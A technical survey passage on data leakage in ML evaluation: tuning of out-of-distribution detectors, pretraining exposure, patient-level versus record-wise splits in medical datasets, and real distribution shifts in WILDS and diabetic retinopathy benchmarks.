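Like duplicates, tuning can weaken the separation between training and test data, because it can leak information even when no image appears twice. ODIN, introduced by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, has two settings: the temperature and the size of the change it makes to each input. They tuned these settings separately for each unknown dataset, using 1,000 images held out from it. They tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes, kept the combination with the lowest FPR@95, and tested it on the remaining images from that dataset.

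Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one unknown dataset and tested it on another, and concluded that the choice of tuning set seemed unimportant. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, most tuning sets gave identical results. But on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures, FPR@95 was 7.5% after tuning on the same dataset and 14.9% after tuning on cropped LSUN scenes. Both are much better than MSP's 40.7%.

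The original Mahalanobis detector had more to tune. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed a score $M_\ell$ at several layers of the network and added them up with weights:

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,M_\ell(x)$$

They chose the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by training a logistic regression to separate known images from unknown ones, using 1,000 images from each pair of datasets. The regression is a small supervised classifier for one particular difference. For example, if early layers respond to the flat colours of house numbers, the regression can give those layers more weight.

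Real systems seldom have examples of the unknown inputs, so Lee and colleagues also tried tuning both detectors on adversarial images instead, which are known images with tiny changes meant to mislead the classifier. The next table gives FPR@95 for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| Unknown set | MSP | ODIN, tuned on this set | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on this set | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
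|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.7% | 37.3% | 87.8% | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.6% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| LSUN | 81.2% | 54.4% | 68.4% | 9.1% | 43.4% |

Without access to the test dataset, the Mahalanobis detector misses 58.1% of the house numbers, compared with 8.1% with access, and ODIN does worse than MSP on them. The Mahalanobis gap is one of the largest in the study. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, access changes the Mahalanobis results by at most 1.2 points.

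Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector without unknown images. They fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000, gave all the Mahalanobis layers equal weight, and chose the size of the input change that most raised the scores of known images. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, ODIN's AUROC on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures fell from 98.5% in the original version to 90.1%, below MSP's 91.5%. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, it rose from 85.2% to 91.1%. The original figures come from separately trained networks, so the differences do not measure the effect of tuning alone.

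Hsu and colleagues still allowed a smaller data leak because they tuned and tested on the same known images. Zhang and colleagues list the Hsu paper among those that tuned on test samples.

In Kapoor and Narayanan's terms, tuning on the test images themselves is a lack of separation. ODIN's procedure fits better in their category for test sets that don't match the claim. Its tuning and test images were different but came from the same dataset, while the claim was about unforeseen inputs.

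### Separate data for tuning

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets. For example, a tester with CIFAR-10 as the known set could choose the threshold using MNIST as the unknown set, then measure accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. They averaged each method's results over 308 such combinations. They found that the usual test with two datasets was too optimistic, and that accuracy approached random guessing as the images became larger and more realistic. Their test is also stricter than AUROC because a badly chosen threshold lowers the method's score.

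A year later, *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) still described most existing methods as tuned on samples from the same out-of-distribution dataset used to test them.

OpenOOD v1.5 requires tuning and test images to come from different classes. For CIFAR, it sets aside 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for tuning. The software tries each method's possible settings on the tuning images and keeps the one with the best AUROC. Zhang and colleagues also use these images to choose which saved version of a network to test.

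Under these rules, ODIN scores 82.9% on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, compared with 88.0% for MSP, and 88.0% on the far-OOD sets, compared with 90.7% for MSP. In 2017, ODIN had beaten MSP on nearly every pair of datasets. The version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines layers scores 46.3% on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, worse than chance. Version 1.5 also uses a different network and leaves out the resized sets with visible artefacts, on which both methods had done well, so tuning may not be the only reason for the low scores.

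The first version of OpenOOD had a more serious flaw. Some methods train on outlier images, and the classes of those images overlapped with the unknown classes in the test. If a network trains on photographs of hamsters labelled "unknown" and the test contains other photographs of hamsters, it only has to recognise hamsters, as in ordinary supervised classification with one extra class. A high score is then no evidence that it would reject an animal missing from its training.

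Zhang and colleagues therefore built a new outlier set for CIFAR. They started with the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597. They provided no outlier images for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to collect any that did not overlap with the test sets.

### The choice of tuning data still matters

Tuning images can give clues about the test images even when the two share no classes. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which is also a test set, so a method's settings can adapt to that collection's style. Lee and Kang's linear detector shows how much this can help, since it scored about seven points higher on datasets it had seen samples from.

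Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several recent detectors on different unknown sets from OpenOOD. Each detector's FPR@95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of detectors could change.

Mondal and colleagues' alternative uses only the classifier's own training data. For CIFAR-10, a tester could leave out ships and frogs, train a network on the other eight classes, and treat the ship and frog pictures as unknown. After repeating this with other classes left out, the tester keeps the detector settings that work best on average and applies them to the network trained on all ten. They report that this consistently beat tuning on random noise or adversarial images for detectors with many settings, and did about as well for those with few. The method requires training many extra networks, and it assumes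 that settings chosen for omitted classes from the same source will also suit other unknown inputs.

Recent papers tune their methods differently. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses tuning images and classes that are separate from those in the test. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports each method's results with the settings that did best on the type of mark being tested. These results show what a method could achieve with ideal settings, but a hospital could not choose those settings in advance without knowing which marks will appear.

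### Pretraining on the "unknown" classes

Many networks are pretrained on a large collection before they learn the known classes. If that collection is ImageNet-21K, it includes all the SSB-hard classes and possibly the test photographs. If the images come from the web, a tester often cannot check what the network was trained on.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on larger datasets generally improved detection, especially for detectors that use features, although the type of pretraining made a large difference. The network's design seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues found that two transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K had no clear advantage over ResNet-50 in detection, although their accuracy on the known images was about five percentage points higher.

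Zhang and colleagues also compared three networks with the same vision transformer design on ImageNet-1K. The first had ordinary supervised training. The second was CLIP, which chose among the class names without further training. The third was DINOv2, which learns from a large collection of photographs without labels or captions. They kept DINOv2 fixed and trained only a final layer on the known classes. With MSP and Max-Logit, DINOv2 beat the supervised network on every detection test. CLIP was much better than the supervised network on the far-OOD sets but had mixed results on the near-OOD sets.

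DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was the best ordinary classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Its lowest FPR@95 was about 16 points below that of ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet-1K. DINOv3 is also hundreds of times larger, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. CLIP-type networks had learned to distinguish most of the pictured objects, but the detectors could not use that ability without the names of the unknown classes.

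It is harder to measure how much of the benefit comes from seeing the unknown classes themselves. The best FPR@95 for EVA02-L, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, is lower than ResNet-50's by 40.0 points on SSB-hard and 42.5 points on NINCO. More than half of NINCO's classes come from Species, a dataset of species chosen to be outside ImageNet-21K. If exposure to the exact classes were the main cause, the drop should be larger on SSB-hard. But SSB-hard also contains many images of known classes, which hide part of the improvement, so the comparison is not decisive.

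### Exposure in text

Text classifiers nearly always start from a language model pretrained on books, news or web pages, so few of the topics in a benchmark are new to them. This helps explain how Uppaal and colleagues separated newsgroup posts from other collections almost perfectly with a RoBERTa model that had not been trained on the known classes.

Pretraining on the test itself is a more serious problem. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, including the labels that mark queries as out of scope. If those labels were in Claude Haiku 4.5's pretraining data, some of its lead over RoBERTa in flagging out-of-scope queries may come from memorised answers. Testing on newly written queries would rule this out, but the pretraining data would still cover their topics.

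### Is pretraining cheating or a fair use of knowledge?

Pretraining on labelled pictures of an "unknown" class can be considered cheating because the network has already learned features that distinguish that class. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks could not tell dogs from cats because its training did not require it to learn the difference. Pretraining on labelled dogs would teach it that difference, so a better score would show that the pretraining covered dogs, not that the detector can recognise something new. The score would be little evidence of how the detector would handle a product invented after the network was trained. Comparisons between methods are also unfair if only some use a pretrained network.

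The opposing argument is that the classifier's list of classes defines what is unknown. Zhang and colleagues describe the goal as identifying images that belong to none of those classes. On this view, a tree app should reject a mushroom whether or not its network's pretraining included mushrooms, just as a botanist may use general knowledge to say that a mushroom is not a tree. Pretraining also differs from the overlap in the first version of OpenOOD, because it teaches the network what mushrooms look like but not that the app should reject them.

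Kapoor and Narayanan's rule about illegitimate features supports the second view when the test evaluates a complete system. The system will still have its pretrained features when it is in use, so relying on them is legitimate. But copies of the test images in the pretraining data are leakage, because nobody can expect future inputs to be in that data.

To test whether a method detects classes its network has never seen, researchers need a network whose training data exclude those classes. They can get one by training from scratch on the known classes, but it is usually weaker than the networks people would use in practice. To compare scoring methods, it is enough to give every method the same network, although the results may not carry over to a network with different pretraining.

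## What happens when the same patient is in both the training and the test set?

Medical datasets often contain several records per person, such as repeated voice recordings, many cells from one blood sample or scans from successive visits. A record-wise split assigns individual records to the training or test set at random, so most people end up in both. A patient-level split, also called subject-wise, keeps all of a person's records in the same set. Two scans of one patient show the same body, usually with the same diagnosis and often from the same scanner, though they may look less alike than the duplicates in CIFAR.

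If a patient's records are in both sets, a model can score well by matching a test record to that patient's training records and repeating the diagnosis. Researchers call this identity confounding. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four invented people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person contributes ten records, a record-wise split gives 100% accuracy, because the training set already includes records that label the person who walks at 0.4 metres per second as healthy. Under a patient-level split, the training set has no records of the person being tested. The model misclassifies the slower healthy person and the faster patient, and accuracy falls to about 50%.

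### How often does the overlap happen?

Suppose each person has $m$ records and the tester puts a share $q$ of all records into the training set. The chance that a test record has at least one sibling there, meaning another record of the same person, is about

$$1-(1-q)^{m-1}$$

If six recordings per person are split 70/30 at random, the chance that a test recording has at least one other recording from the same person in the training set is $1-0.3^5$, or 99.8%. On average, 3.5 of the person's other five recordings are in the training set. With two records per person, such as photographs of the left and right eye, the chance is still 70%.

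Record-wise splits used to be common. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and 28 of them had split their data this way. The median error was 5.6% in those papers, compared with 13.0% in papers with patient-level splits. The papers studied different tasks, so the split may not explain the whole gap.

In some datasets, a few columns are enough to identify the patient. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) describes a collection of 29,083 chest X-rays, each with 11 values from the patient's health record. These values and the eight diagnostic labels are the same for all X-rays of one patient, even from admissions years apart. The collection has only 9,821 different combinations of values, and all but 152 of these combinations each belong to only one patient. A decision tree or a nearest-neighbour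 model could therefore look up the diagnosis without using the X-ray. A patient-level split removes this shortcut, but the labels may still be wrong for some X-rays. They come from one admission per patient, so they may describe a pneumonia that the patient did not have when the X-ray was taken.

### A model that learns only identity

To see how the overlap can affect confidence, suppose 100 people each record their voice ten times. Each person has a distinct pitch that barely changes between recordings, and a coin toss decides their diagnosis. Pitch therefore identifies the person but carries no information about the disease. For each test recording, the classifier finds the training recording with the closest pitch and predicts that recording's diagnosis with 100% probability.

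Under a record-wise split, the training recording closest to a test recording almost always comes from the same person, so the diagnosis is right. If the data is split by patient instead, the closest recording comes from someone else, whose diagnosis matches only half the time.

| Measure | Record-wise split | Patient-level split |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | About 50% |
| Average confidence | 100% | 100% |
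| ECE | 0 | About 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0 | About 0.5 |
| Selective risk, answering every question | 0% | About 50% |

On the record-wise test, the model appears perfectly accurate and calibrated. On new patients, its Brier score is 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Abstention cannot help, because every prediction has the same confidence and no threshold separates right from wrong. Recalibrating the model on more recordings of the same people would not help either, since 100% confidence is correct for them. The tester would need recordings of other people to discover that the right confidence for new patients is 50%.

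Real features usually carry information about both the disease and the person, so the effect is smaller and has to be measured.

### The Parkinson's voice recordings

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect of having the same patient in both sets. They used a UCI dataset with 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom have Parkinson's disease. Their main classifier is a form of logistic regression that uses 22 acoustic features. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

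Datta and Miranda Soberanis ran this test twice, changing only whether all of a person's recordings had to stay in the same part of the data. Keeping them together lowered AUROC, here the probability that a patient's recording gets a higher risk than a healthy person's, from 89.2% to 69.3%. The 95% interval for the 20.0-point difference, calculated by resampling whole people, was 8.7 to 33.0 points. They call the familiar result for this dataset inflated rather than spurious because the classifier still does better than chance on new people.

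Calculating AUROC for each part separately and averaging the results gave a gap of 17.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 37.1. The interval is wide because only eight of the 32 people are healthy, which leaves one or two healthy people in each part.

The choice of measure can also hide the problem. In a second comparison, which also changed the class weights and how the data were divided, AUROC fell from 89.2% to 78.0%, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 96.0% to 92.9%. The area under the precision-recall curve stays high because three quarters of the people have the disease, so even random scores would reach about 75%.

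A more flexible model did not remove the gap. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 82.9% on the same patient-level parts.

The same team also examined 5,875 recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, about 140 per person. They predicted a severity score and measured performance with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. $R^2$ was 0.105 with a record-wise split and −0.037 with a patient-level split, so for new patients the model did no better than predicting the average. The patient-level model relied most on age, which differs between people but hardly changes from one recording to the next. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the record-wise model had mostly learned to identify individual patients.

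### Blood cells, eyes and brain scans

The gap is much smaller in some other datasets. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, used 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people to detect leukaemia. A random split raised AUROC by 3.9 points for both classifiers in the comparison. Both used features from a network that Albzour did not train on the cells. Albzour suspects that a network trained on the cells would gain more from the overlap, because it could learn each patient's staining and texture, but did not test this.

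Performance dropped further when Albzour tested the classifiers on 28 people from a separate part of the collection. The AUROC of one of the two classifiers fell from 88.0% in cross-validation with a patient-level split to 74.4% on these people. Some of this drop may be due to chance because the sample is so small, but it is more than three times the effect of the random split.

Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, used a dataset with photographs of both eyes of each patient. They moved the left eyes of 362 test patients into the training set, removed the same number of other eyes from it, and tested the resulting model on the patients' right eyes. They tested a second model, trained without any images of these patients, on the same right eyes. Averaged over eight classes and three training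 runs, AUROC was 92.5% for the model trained with the left eyes and 91.3% for the second model.

The advantage disappeared on 276 eyes of patients whom neither model had seen, which suggests that it came from training on the test patients' other eyes. The advantage was positive in all three runs, but in the run tested for significance, its 95% interval included zero (−0.4 to 3.2 points). Each test eye has only one counterpart, which is often misleading because in about half of all cases, a patient has a given disease in one eye only. Recalling the left eye's diagnosis would then give the wrong answer for the right eye.

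The largest gap comes from brain scans. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, trained a network to distinguish healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease, using repeated scans of 111 people. Accuracy was 97.3% with a record-wise split and 67.1% with a patient-level split.

Rumala then tested the networks on scans of 26 other people, with equal numbers of scans from each class, so guessing would get 33.3% right. The networks from the record-wise split got 38.7% right and those from the patient-level split got 42.2%, which was not a significant difference. The patient-level split therefore did not produce clearly better networks. Its accuracy estimate was closer to the result on these people, but still 25 percentage points too high.

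| Data | People | Measure | Record-wise split | Patient-level split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's voice recordings | 32 | AUROC | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Leukaemia cells | 73 | AUROC | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Paired eye photographs | 3,332 | AUROC, mean of eight classes | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Brain scans | 111 | Accuracy | 97.3% | 67.1% |
| Phone sensors, type of movement | 30 | Accuracy | 98% | 91% to 93% |

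The last row comes from Saeb and colleagues, who used phone sensors to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting. With a record-wise split, the error was about 2% whether they used two people or 30. With a patient-level split, the error fell from 27% with two people to between 7% and 9% with 30. Everyone performed all six activities, so the model could not recall one label per person. With the record-wise split, it benefited from having already seen how each person in the test set walks and sits.

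The number of people probably explains part of the variation between the other rows too. It is harder to tell 3,332 people apart than 32, and a model that has seen more people is better prepared for a new one. But the studies also differ in their models, features and number of records per person, and the table doesn't show how much each difference matters.

### Does the overlap also make confidence look better?

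None of these studies compared calibration under the two splits. Albzour and Ullah and colleagues report calibration errors, but only for patients who were not in the training set. The claim that overlap makes calibration look better is therefore an inference from the accuracy results and examples like the coin toss.

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) uses brain tumour scans from a public source that has no patient identifiers. The study kept near-identical images on the same side of the split, but without identifiers it could not do the same for different images of one patient. It warns that the entropy of the predictions and the ECE could therefore look better than they would on new patients, and that its threshold for passing a scan to a doctor could be too optimistic.

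A short calculation shows when the inference holds. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} \ge |\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}|$$

Rumala does not report confidence, but if it had averaged 90% under both splits, ECE would have been at least 0.07 with the record-wise split and at least 0.23 with the patient-level split. With an average confidence of 80%, the minimums would have been 0.17 and 0.13, so the record-wise result could have been worse. Overlap therefore makes an overconfident model appear better calibrated, but it can make a cautious model appear underconfident. Average confidence may also differ between the splits, since a model is likely to be more confident about patients in its training set.

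Wu and colleagues' NEO-Tab benchmark measures this effect directly for new-class detection, although it covers sellers and students as well as patients. Detectors often scored higher when the test rows from known classes came from entities also in the training set, because rows from new entities looked unfamiliar.

Because of the same effect, a detector whose threshold is set to accept 95% of new records from patients in the training set may reject far more than 5% of records from new patients. On the hand-gesture table in NEO-Tab, for example, a threshold of 60% confidence would have rejected more than half of the known rows from new people.

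Patient overlap is only one reason to test an uncertainty score before trusting it. In *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026), the disagreement between Monte Carlo dropout runs moved in the wrong direction when average values replaced missing measurements.

### The dispute over patient-level splits

Saeb and colleagues argue that the split should imitate the intended use. A system that will diagnose new patients needs a test on people who are absent from the training set. They supported this with simulated data, in which each value is a sum of four parts:

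value = disease effect + personal offset + variation between records + feature effect

The disease effect raises the values of patients and lowers those of healthy people by the same amount. The personal offset is random and makes people differ for reasons unrelated to the disease. When Saeb and colleagues made these offsets larger in a small group, the patient-level error rose sharply but the record-wise error did not, because the training data already included records with each person's offset. Tests on ten new simulated people showed that the patient-level estimate was close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was much too low.

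Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debate this advice in the three contributions to *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Max Little, who had reviewed the original paper, accepts that a model can confuse a patient's identity with disease but doubts that patient-level splits are the remedy.

Little starts from the assumption behind cross-validation, that the training and test records are independent and come from the same distribution. A random split satisfies this assumption if records cluster around each person's own values but don't otherwise depend on each other. Splitting the same data by person violates it, because the people in the test set have different values from everyone in the training set.

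The model may then underfit, missing part of the pattern that links the features to the disease. If only one person in the study has a certain form of the disease, no model can learn that form while that person is in the test set. The patient-level error might therefore be too high, rather than the record-wise error too low. Little points to voice recordings in which one feature was distributed differently for every person, while successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated.

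Little also warns that patient-level splits can give false reassurance. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age. It will still do well on new people from the same study, so the split does not reveal the problem.

Gaël Varoquaux agrees that models can underfit across people, but concludes that in a clinical setting the intended use should determine how the data is split. If the model will diagnose new patients, all of a person's records should go in either the training set or the test set. If it will follow a known patient over time, it should be trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. Saeb and colleagues add that a random record-wise split is wrong even for this second use, because the model could train on records made after the ones it is tested on. They also note that, in a small study with such a split, nose length would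 be enough to diagnose Parkinson's disease.

The argument for patient-level splits is stronger when the system is meant for new patients. Little's random split estimates the error on further records of the same people. A new patient differs from everyone in the training set, so the mismatch Little objects to is part of the task. Underfitting is still a concern in small studies, because each held-out person leaves fewer people to learn from. But if underfitting had been the main cause of the gap in the brain scan study, the networks should have done better on new people than the patient-level split predicted, and they did much worse.

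### A test for identity confounding

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, designed a test to separate the two explanations:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, so that all records of one person get the same new label.
2. Split the records at random and train the classifier on the shuffled labels.
3. Measure its AUROC on the test records, and repeat with many other shuffles.

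Shuffling the labels between people breaks the link between the features and the disease, but each person still has the same label in the training and test sets. A classifier that cannot recognise people should score about 50%. A classifier that scores much higher is identifying people, and underfitting cannot explain its score.

They applied the test to voice recordings from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They chose 11 patients and 11 healthy people of matching ages, each with at least 100 recordings. A random forest had an AUROC of 95.2% with the real diagnoses and a median of 95.4% with shuffled ones, so its high score was no evidence that it had learned anything about the disease. Scores with shuffled diagnoses were also high in a second task, in which people tapped on the screen. But the score with the real diagnoses was higher than nearly all of them, so that classifier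 had also learned something about the disease.

The test is also evidence against Little's argument about clustered records. Little considers a random split valid when each person's records vary independently around that person's own average. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated such records with no disease effect, and the random forest still had an AUROC of 89%.

Their results also partly support Little. With a patient-level split, the tapping classifier detected the disease more reliably as the number of people rose from 22 to 290, which suggests that it had been underfitting. They conclude that underfitting occurs but cannot explain the gap on its own.

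In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on the 195 recordings that Datta and Miranda Soberanis later used. Scores with shuffled labels were again well above 50%, so identity confounding probably causes at least part of the 20-point gap.

A median slightly above 50% is harder to interpret. In another simulation, people differed only in whether they had the disease, and the median with shuffled labels was still 55%. A shuffle can by chance give most of the true patients the same new label, and the classifier can then use signs of the disease to predict that label.

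The test works with any performance measure, so a tester could use it with the Brier score to study confidence. Shuffled diagnoses contain no medical information, so a model that predicts them with high and accurate confidence must be recognising individual patients.

### Practical traps

GroupKFold, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, keeps all of a person's records in the same fold, or part of the data. Researchers often shuffle the rows and call it again to get a new division. This can fail without producing an error, because GroupKFold assigns people to folds by their number of records and the order of the rows has little influence. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the voice data ten times and got the same division each time. A standard deviation over ten such repeats does not measure how much the result depends on who is in which fold.

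When several people have the same number of records, the order in which the software sorts them affects the results, and this order can differ between computers. AUROC on the voice data ranged from 76% to 81% depending on the order. For the main comparison, the researchers used another function, StratifiedGroupKFold, with its shuffling option turned on, and checked that it produced ten different divisions.

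The order of the processing steps also matters. Rumala also made extra training images by flipping and rotating the brain scans. When this happened before the split, altered copies of the same scan could end up on both sides of the split. Accuracy was 81.3% in cross-validation but only 40.4% on new people.

When long recordings are cut into short windows, a training window and a test window can share some seconds, come from the same recording, or come from different recordings of the same person. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* therefore describes leakage as a hierarchy. Removing the shared seconds lowered performance, but performance was still better than on new patients. A model could benefit from having seen a patient even when the whole test recording was new.

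A patient-level split does not prevent every other kind of leak. Datta and Miranda Soberanis examined blood samples from 59 people, one sample each, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity. When they used everyone's diagnosis to choose the 50 most informative measurements before splitting, AUROC was 99.8%. When they chose the measurements within each training set, it was 71.1%. When they instead chose the measurements that varied most, without using the diagnoses, it made no difference whether they did so before or after splitting.

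Error bars can also be wrong, because thousands of records from a few dozen people are not thousands of independent cases. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies in which the features had no relation to the diagnosis and split the data correctly by person. An analysis that treated every record as independent still found a significant effect in 70% to 80% of the studies, instead of the intended 5%. Averaging the predictions for each person and then resampling people lowered the rate to between 10% and 17%.

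Alve's own method shuffles the diagnoses between people and repeats the entire analysis, including the choice of model, after each shuffle. Its false alarm rate was between 2.5% and 10%. Repeating the choice of model matters when researchers try several models and report the best. With eight candidate models, shuffling only after choosing the best one gave false alarms in 24% of the studies, compared with 4% when the choice was repeated after each shuffle.

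The leukaemia results show how much a conclusion can depend on whether the unit of analysis is the cell or the person. Albzour compared the best network with the weakest on 1,867 cells from 28 people. Treating the cells as independent gave a p-value of about $10^{-71}$, which would practically rule out chance. Resampling whole people gave overlapping 95% intervals for the AUROC, 76.7% to 93.4% for the best network and 46.8% to 79.7% for the weakest.

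## Do results hold on real changes of hospital, place and time?

A patient-level split tests a model on new patients, but they usually come from the same hospitals as those in the training set. Their tissue samples went through the same staining process and scanners. When a system moves to another hospital, the staining, the scanners, and the age and health of the patients can all change at once.

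Many benchmarks imitate real changes by artificially corrupting the data. With ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, for example, the tester knows exactly what changed and by how much. In a real shift, many things change together, and the tester often doesn't know which of them matter.

### What each split holds out

| Split | New in the test | Same as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Record-wise | Individual records | Patients, hospitals, diseases |
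| Patient-level | Patients | Hospitals and their equipment, diseases |
| Hospital | Patients, equipment, staining, local practice | Diseases |
| Disease | A disease that is absent from training | Usually hospitals and equipment |

Suppose a model detects breast cancer cells in lymph node slides. Splitting the data by patient tests whether it detects them in new patients whose slides have a familiar colour, while splitting by hospital tests whether it still does so when another laboratory's stain makes the tissue look different. If none of the slides contain lymphoma, a cancer that starts in the lymphatic system itself, neither split tests how the model responds to it. That needs a separate test, because an unseen disease is a semantic shift and a hospital split tests covariate shift.

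### The WILDS collection

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occurred in practice. The table describes four of them. Its "comparison" column gives a model's score without the shift, or the closest substitute the data allowed.

| Dataset | Task | Training data | Test data | Measure | Comparison | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumour tissue in a small piece of a slide | Three hospitals | Another hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
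| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Over 200 automatic cameras | Cameras in other places | Macro F1 | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| FMoW | Name the land use in a satellite image | Before 2013 | 2016 and later | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | 5,008 reviewers | Other reviewers | Accuracy | 71.9% | 53.8% |

Camelyon17 has about 450,000 image patches from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, the fourth supplies images for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and the fifth supplies the test images. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its slides looked the most different.

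The iWildCam benchmark randomly assigns whole camera locations to training, tuning or test. A new location brings a different background, lighting and mix of animals. The test set excludes photographs of any species missing from the training set, so the benchmark tests new places but not new species. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

The Amazon dataset tests models on reviewers who were not in the training data. Of its two scores, 71.9% is the average accuracy and 53.8% is the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Unfamiliarity with the reviewers does not explain the whole gap between the scores, because some reviewers would be harder than average even if the model had seen their earlier reviews.

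Another weakness of the Camelyon17 comparison is that the 93.2% comes from patches of the same 30 slides that supplied the training patches, which is the same problem as in a record-wise split. In a cleaner test, Koh and colleagues moved one slide from the fifth hospital into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The slides were therefore not simply harder to classify, since adding one slide from that hospital to the training set removed much of the error.

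WILDS, like the tabular collection TableShift, contains only shifts that lower performance. Koh and colleagues left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including changes of user and year in Yelp reviews. WILDS therefore can't be used to estimate how often real shifts lower performance.

### Why accuracy fell at the fifth hospital

Much of the drop on Camelyon17 has a specific technical cause, as Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, found. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature $h$ by its average $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

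$$z = \frac{h-m}{s}$$

During training, $m$ and $s$ come from the current batch of images, but during testing the network normally uses running averages stored during training. Suppose a feature that responds to pink has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at the training hospitals. A typical patch then gets $z = 0$. If the new hospital's stain raises the average to 5, a typical patch gets $z = 3$, and the later layers receive a value that was rare in training.

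Seligmann and colleagues calculated $m$ and $s$ from the test batches instead. This closed the gap between the familiar hospitals and the new one, improved calibration, and made the results vary much less between training runs. However, this method requires a batch of images from the new hospital, and each prediction then depends on the other images in the batch. They concluded that the dataset was less interesting for a fair comparison of uncertainty methods, because one type of layer caused much of the failure.

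### Eye scans from another country and with more severe disease

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested whether uncertainty can decide which patients a doctor should see. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Experts grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced form), and the classifier has to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, which threaten sight. The benchmark has two shifts:

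- **Country shift.** The model trains on 35,126 images from EyePACS, a collection from the United States, and the test uses 2,929 images from APTOS, an Indian collection with different patients and cameras and noisier pictures.
- **Severity shift.** The model trains only on EyePACS images of grades 0 to 2, and the test uses 3,524 images of grades 3 and 4.

The severe cases still belong to a class the model was trained on, since grade 2 already counts as sight-threatening. The second shift therefore tests a more advanced form of a known disease rather than an unknown disease.

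In both tests, the system refers the images with the highest total entropy to a doctor and diagnoses the rest. If uncertainty is informative, performance on the remaining images should improve as the system refers more. The next table shows AUROC for separating sick from healthy eyes under the country shift, and accuracy under the severity shift. Each ensemble has three members.

| Method | India: none referred | India: 50% referred | India: 70% referred | Severe: none referred | Severe: 50% referred |
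|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% | 86.4% | 99.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2% | 91.2% | 67.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| Variational inference | 91.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 86.7% |

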